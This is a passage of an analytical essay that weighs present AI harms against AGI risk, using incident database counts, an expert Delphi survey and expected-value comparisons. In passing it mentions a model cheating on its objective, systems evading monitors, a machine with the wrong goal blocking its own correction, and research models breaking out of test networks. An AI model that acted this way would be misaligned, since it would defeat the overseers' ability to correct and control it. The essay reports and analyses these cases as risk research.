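Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has long argued that people need not choose between near-term and long-term AI risks, because some actions reduce both. He made the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Baum, 2016) and developed it in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which calls the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". He thought it more important to distinguish people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from those who care about its effects on society. Those who care about the effects could together encourage AI researchers to take them seriously, support research on safer designs, and promote policies that help in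 both the near and the long term. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also called the division a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between near-term and long-term concerns.

Prunkl and Whittlestone explain that the division between "near-term" and "long-term" is misleading because it mixes up four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and they do not always go together. A policing program in use today, for example, may create records that affect a district for decades. Researchers who use only these two categories are likely to neglect such lasting effects of current systems.

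The dangers also share causes. Dietterich and Horvitz saw the same fault in a speeding car and an out-of-control superintelligence, and o3's cheating is a small-scale version of the paperclip story. A method that stops models from exploiting a flawed objective would help today's customers and might help with AGI.

But some present harms have other causes. Much research on AGI risk is about making systems do what their developers or users intend. This does not help when the intention is the problem, as when someone makes sexual images of a stranger or a company exploits the workers who filter its data. Nor does it address every case of discrimination. Correcting the health program that underestimated Black patients' needs required medical records and knowledge of unequal access to care rather than a theory of how machines acquire goals.

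| Remedy | Use against present harms | Use against AGI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Access for outside investigators to models and training data | Finds poor proxies and the causes of incidents | Shows how training produces unwanted goals |
| Monitoring what agents do and write | Can stop a break-in early | Helps unless the system learns to evade the monitor |
| Comparing a program's effects on different groups | Finds discrimination | Little |
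| Proof of consent for image models of real people | Makes abuse harder | None |
| Research on how to control systems more capable than people | Little at first | Direct |

The premise that AGI work does little about present harms therefore holds for discrimination and sexual images, but is largely false for cheating models and runaway agents. People who disagree strongly about AGI can still agree on much of the policy. The AI Futures researchers describe Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies, since both groups would support transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

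### Harm that has to be prevented in advance

Bostrom and Russell give the strongest reason to put long-term risks first. People usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, as when researchers found the fault in the health program and the manufacturer repaired it. This method fails if an accident leaves nobody able to make the repair. A machine more capable than people and with the wrong goal would have reason to prevent them from correcting it, so they might not be able to recover from the first serious failure. People would then need a safe design before they built the machine. If that design takes decades to develop, the work has to begin while the danger still looks speculative.

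In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell answered Ng with comparisons of his own. He wrote that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would wait 49 years before looking for a way to stop it. He also compared AI companies to people who plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* against talk of an "AI doomsday", states the general rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it.

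This is a good argument for starting some of the work early, but a less convincing one for putting AGI above everything else. The rule applies to any imaginable irreversible disaster, so people still need evidence to decide which ones to take seriously. Early work also has to be useful, and Ng doubted that it would be. The first failure may not be irreversible if weaker systems fail first in similar ways, as OpenAI's agents perhaps did. People can learn from such failures, unless stronger systems fail in some new way.

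The answer depends on values as well as facts. Some people who prioritize AGI risks count the loss of all future generations, so they consider extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that other people think they owe more to those already living, or to the worst off. Someone with that view could accept every AGI forecast and still choose to help a patient whom a hospital's software has overlooked.

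### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh questions the assumption that an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, must come as a single event. She calls this assumption the "decisive" hypothesis. Under her alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

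She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake recordings have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could perhaps manage any one of these problems alone, but each makes the others worse. Unemployed citizens who no longer know which news to believe are harder to govern, and a government that responds with more surveillance loses more of their trust.

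The hypothesis depends on whether harms outpace repairs, as a simple model shows. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and collapses at zero. Harms from AI remove 6 points a year, and repairs restore 4. After 20 years it has 60 points left, and a war or pandemic that removes 60 will make it collapse. If repairs restored 6 points a year, the same shock would leave it with 40. The harms are equally large in both cases, so researchers would have to measure both harm and recovery to tell whether a society is approaching collapse.

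Kasirzadeh does not try to establish where the threshold lies, and her scenario illustrates the idea without showing that it is likely. By the tests above, accumulative risk is also speculative, because nobody has observed such a collapse or can give it a reliable probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share her concern about gradual damage, think it unlikely to become existential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that present-day AI could increase existential risks from other sources.

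If either view is right, someone who cares only about humanity's survival has a reason to work on present harms, but only those that weaken a society's ability to recover, such as attacks on power grids. An unfair loan refusal would be among their lowest priorities, although it may be a serious injustice to the person refused.

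## Comparing the size of the risks

Arguments about which AI dangers deserve priority usually include a claim about their size, for instance that present harms will affect more people than any catastrophe is likely to. Researchers can check such a claim by counting harms that have already happened or by asking people to estimate the chance of future ones.

### Incidents in the press

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open collection of cases in which AI systems have harmed people or nearly done so. Its sources include journalists, and human editors check each submission. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The yearly number was below 100 until 2022.

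The news site Cybernews counted only 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database. Voice&Data (2026) reports that 179 of these, or 52%, involved deepfakes, synthetic voices, videos or images that imitate someone. Deepfakes featured in 107 of the 132 fraud cases.

The totals probably differ because the editors keep adding older cases. Stanford HAI notes that the numbers change continually, even for past years, so its totals may not match others from the same database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 108 additions between November 2025 and January 2026, including one for an event in 2020. Sixteen late additions for 2025 would explain the gap. Whatever those 16 cases were about, the share involving deepfakes would still be between 49% and 54%.

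Malicious use and accidents appear in the database in roughly equal numbers. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the entries, tagged 51% of incidents as intentional. Fraud, scams and manipulation made up 329 of its 426 cases of malicious use. Only 2% of all incidents happened before the system involved was released. OpenAI's research model was also unreleased when it broke into Hugging Face.

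### Why the totals mislead

The database misses most victims. The FBI received about 22,000 AI-related complaints in 2025, roughly 167 for every fraud case in the database, even though the database covers the whole world. Stanford HAI notes that the database favours English-language media and prominent cases.

A count of incidents does not measure how much harm they did. A woman in Florida lost $15,000 to scammers who imitated her daughter's voice. In China, fraudsters posing as the actor Jin Dong deceived many of his fans, one of whom nearly divorced her husband. A list of incidents can give these two cases equal weight.

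Diffuse harms are the hardest to count this way. A patient whom a hospital's program wrongly ranks too low for extra care does not know it, so she cannot tell a reporter. The health program that Obermeyer's group examined might produce only one entry, in the year someone exposed it, however many patients it misjudged.

Counts also rise when journalists pay more attention. Suppose AI caused 23,300 harmful events in both 2024 and 2025, and the press reported 1% of them in the first year and 1.55% in the second. The database would then show 233 incidents followed by 361, almost exactly the recorded increase, without any increase in harm. Part of the recorded rise may well be real, since fraudsters now have better tools, but the totals cannot show how much.

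Reports of a harm can also fall because attention has moved elsewhere. According to TIME, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports about people's dealings with chatbots rose, including cases of psychosis linked to ChatGPT. The drop in discrimination reports does not show that lenders and employers became fairer. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that voluntary reporting biases its data and that trends are only indicative. One of its researchers, Simon Mylius, is working with the database on methods borrowed from disease surveillance, where recorded infections can similarly rise because more people have been tested.

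Incident counts cannot include disasters that have not happened, and they also depend on how incidents are collected. The OECD's monitor, which automatically searches news in many languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database holds for all of 2025.

### Asking 272 experts

For risks without a record, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the judgments of 272 specialists from 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

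The participants considered 24 risks from a list that condenses 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. They rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 specialists. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. Damage that is harder to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy, also qualified. These thresholds are not equivalent, because equating a million deaths with $100 billion would value each life at $100,000, which few people would accept. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths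 instead of one million.

If AI-related fraud losses continued for five years at the rate that victims reported to the FBI in 2025, they would total about $4.5 billion, which falls on the fourth level, "severe". Losses would have to be about 22 times as high to reach the financial threshold for a catastrophe. A catastrophe in this study is therefore very large, but it need not threaten humanity's survival.

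The experts answered separately for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
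| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Fraud, discrimination and unreliable systems were also between 5% and 10% with pragmatic mitigations, which is still high for harms that people usually think of as affecting individuals. An expert might have imagined a wave of fraud that wrecks confidence in banks, or a government that uses biased software to persecute a minority.

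The first two rows overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the use of AI to attack others, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. A biological weapon made with a model's help could belong to both. The ranking therefore cannot show whether malicious use is a larger danger than unintended behaviour.

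The estimates for individual risks also can't be added together to give an overall probability. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, if the risks were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated.

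### What mitigation would change

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk. They reduced the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points and from misalignment by about 8, a little under half in each case. They reduced the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half.

These figures may not show where safety work would do most good. Some measures may already be under way, and a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 11%. The scenario description was also deliberately short, so one expert may have imagined better software tests and another a licensing system for powerful models. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate these effects.

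Even with mitigations in place, the experts gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. These were the first three in the table, plus environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Several participants said such risks persist because of economic forces that no change to a model would remove. For example, the companies that build the best systems also earn the money to build the next ones.

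### Severity and concern

A risk can rank high on average severity without having the highest chance of catastrophe. A risk certain to do "substantial" harm, the third of the five levels, would have the same average severity, 3, as one with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic, but only the second could be a catastrophe. False information was among the top five risks for average severity, at 3.44. Misalignment was not, although it had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information.

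When all the participants chose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, the order changed again:

- Weapons and cyberattacks: 26.8% of participants.
- Concentration of power: 23.5%.
- Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale: 22.1%.
- Loss of a shared sense of reality: 21.6%.
- Dangerous capabilities: 21.6%.

If the experts had each picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. Even the most popular choice got only a little more than twice that share, so the experts were far from agreement. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about conspicuous risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale does not capture. A teacher who sees pupils stop thinking for themselves may be more troubled than a severity rating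 based on deaths and financial losses would suggest.

### Why forecasting tournaments give lower figures

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was held in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its participants, who included specialists and superforecasters, forecast disasters and tried to change each other's minds. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. For an AI catastrophe by 2030, they give a range from 0.01%, the superforecasters' estimate, to 0.35%, the specialists' estimate.

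The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the specialists' 0.35% and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The tournament's catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold was a million deaths or a large enough loss of another kind. If each tenfold increase in a disaster's death toll makes it about three times less likely, an 800-fold increase makes it about 28 times less likely. On that assumption, the specialists' estimate corresponds to about 10% for a million deaths, about half the Delphi figure, and the superforecasters' estimate corresponds to less than 0.3%.

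The estimates also depend on who is asked. In long-range studies, specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than superforecasters do. Specialists may know dangers that generalists overlook, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to study it and to answer a survey about it. Some Delphi participants nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people through channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. Experts rated only risks in their own field, which may have raised the figures further, since people often choose a field because it worries them.

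The form of the question may also have affected the answers. A person with no opinion who has to divide 100 points among five boxes might put 20 in each, which would count as a 20% chance of catastrophe. An even spread gives an average severity of 3, and the Delphi experts' top risks averaged about 3.5, so they did not simply do this. But a scale with a box marked "catastrophic" encourages people to put some points in it. Even with mitigations, none of the 24 risks received less than 5% in that box. It is easier to answer 0.01% in a tournament where forecasters give a single probability.

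Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since 2.5% is also within an order of magnitude of 21.5%. They describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as frequencies tested against events. The tournament's long-range forecasts are also untested, and some of its participants would probably answer differently after the events of 2026. The Delphi study is more useful for comparing risks than for establishing how likely each one is.

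### A break-even calculation

Even uncertain probabilities can help, because a comparison requires only knowing whether a probability is above or below a certain point. Suppose that a present harm is certain to kill 1,000 people a year for five years, or 5,000 in all. A possible disaster that would kill *D* people has the same expected number of deaths if its probability over those five years is

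*p* = 5,000/*D*.

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 800 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| 8 billion, roughly everyone alive | 1 in 1.6 million |

On this measure, the disaster is the larger risk by any of the estimates above. The superforecasters' 0.01% is 16 times the break-even probability for 800 million deaths and implies 80,000 expected deaths. The specialists' 0.35% implies 2.8 million. The Delphi figure is harder to use because it includes catastrophes that kill nobody. But even if only one in 43 of the catastrophes the experts had in mind would kill a million people, the probability for dangerous capabilities would reach the 0.5% in the first row.

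The result depends on the size of the present harm. If that harm killed 100,000 people a year, the break-even probability for a disaster that killed 800 million would rise to 1 in 1,600, or about 0.06%. That lies between the two groups' estimates, so the disaster would be the larger risk by the specialists' estimate but not by the superforecasters'.

As with uplift, the present harm's toll should include only deaths that would not have happened without AI.

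The table compares a certain harm with an unlikely disaster, not near-term risks with AGI. A million deaths from a disease engineered with the help of a present-day model would be a near-term harm. Someone who accepts the calculation might therefore fund protection against biological weapons before protection against superintelligence.

### Probabilities too small to estimate

Nobody can tell by observation whether the chance of extinction in the next five years is 1 in 1.6 million or 1 in 160 million. Expected deaths from extinction would equal those from the present harm at the higher probability, but would be only a hundredth as many at the lower one. The tournament's two groups gave probabilities that differed 35-fold for a less extreme event. A comparison that depends on such estimates may reflect little more than the temperament of the person who made them.

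However, this objection also applies to anyone who is confident that the probability is tiny. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in "Probing the Improbable" (2010) that an estimate of a very small risk must allow for a mistake in the argument behind it. Suppose an analyst believes she has proved that an AI disaster is impossible before 2030, but admits a 1 in 1,000 chance that her proof is wrong. If it is wrong, she would put the risk at 1%. Her overall estimate should then be about 1 in 100,000, which is 16 times the break-even probability for everyone's death.

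The reply makes extremely low figures hard to defend, but it does not support any particular higher figure. The answer would be completely different if the analyst put the risk at one in a million after finding a mistake in her proof. The calculation is too sensitive to such guesses to rank the risks of extinction within five years. It is more reliable for disasters that kill about a million people, because a 0.5% risk is large enough to discuss using evidence about laboratories, materials and defences.

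### When tiny chances outweigh everything

Maximising expected value can also lead to absurd conclusions, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly a lie, but however small a probability he gives to the mugger keeping it, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. If Pascal maximises expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

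Counting future generations creates a similar problem. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, the break-even probability for the 5,000 deaths falls to 1 in 20 billion. Almost any extinction scenario would then outweigh a harm that is killing people today.

One response is to ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that people should treat any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which he does not fear. But the result depends on how someone divides up the risk. A danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century has about a 1 in 100,000 chance in any one year, so someone who applied Buffon's rule each year would ignore it for the whole century.

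The objection is a good reason to distrust an argument that works only because the imagined loss is vast. It has less force against the estimates for 2030, because the superforecasters' figure is exactly at Buffon's limit and the specialists' is 35 times higher. Neither figure is small enough to dismiss for its size alone, so anyone who rejects them has to argue that they are wrong.

### Harms other than death

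Counting only deaths leaves out harms such as a refused loan or a fake sexual image. Health economists measure injuries in lost years of healthy life, and the same method can include some other harms. If 100,000 people were victims of fake sexual images, and each lost the equivalent of a tenth of a healthy year to distress, they would lose 10,000 years in total, the same as 250 people who each die with 40 years left to live.

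The number depends almost entirely on the value given to the distress, and victims may disagree about that value. The method also treats a wrong as if it were an illness. Two applicants may lose the same amount of money when a bank turns them down, but if the bank rejected one because of her race, she has a complaint that the other does not. The Delphi scale includes rights, privacy and discrimination alongside deaths and money. Setting its levels still requires a judgment about how much discrimination is as bad as a million deaths, and the researchers accept that the levels may not match across types of harm.

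### What more money would achieve

Spending on a smaller risk can save more lives than spending on a larger one. Suppose that one danger carries 80,000 expected deaths and another 5,000. If £10 million spent on the first reduces its probability by 0.01%, it saves eight lives on average. If the same sum prevents 2% of the deaths from the second, it saves 100. But if researchers found a way to cut the first danger by 1% for £10 million, the money would save 800 lives.

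Saeri and colleagues cite an international risk management standard that advises organisations to divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. Under that rule, the first danger in this example would get 16 times as much money, whether or not anyone knew how to reduce it. A better rule is to spend each additional pound where it prevents the most harm. Because people usually take the easiest measures first, this often means dividing the money among several risks. It also favours neglected problems, where nobody has yet tried the easy measures.

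The Delphi study did not cover how well particular measures work or what they cost, so it cannot supply the figures for such a rule. A few cases are clear without those figures. For example, checking whether a test network is open to the internet takes little time and could have prevented Anthropic's three break-ins. But nobody can say how much another £10 million of research would reduce the chance that a future system permanently escapes control.

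The experts rated users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI. A developer that delays a model to make it safer bears the cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. It therefore has reason to stop spending on safety even when spending more would prevent more harm than it costs.
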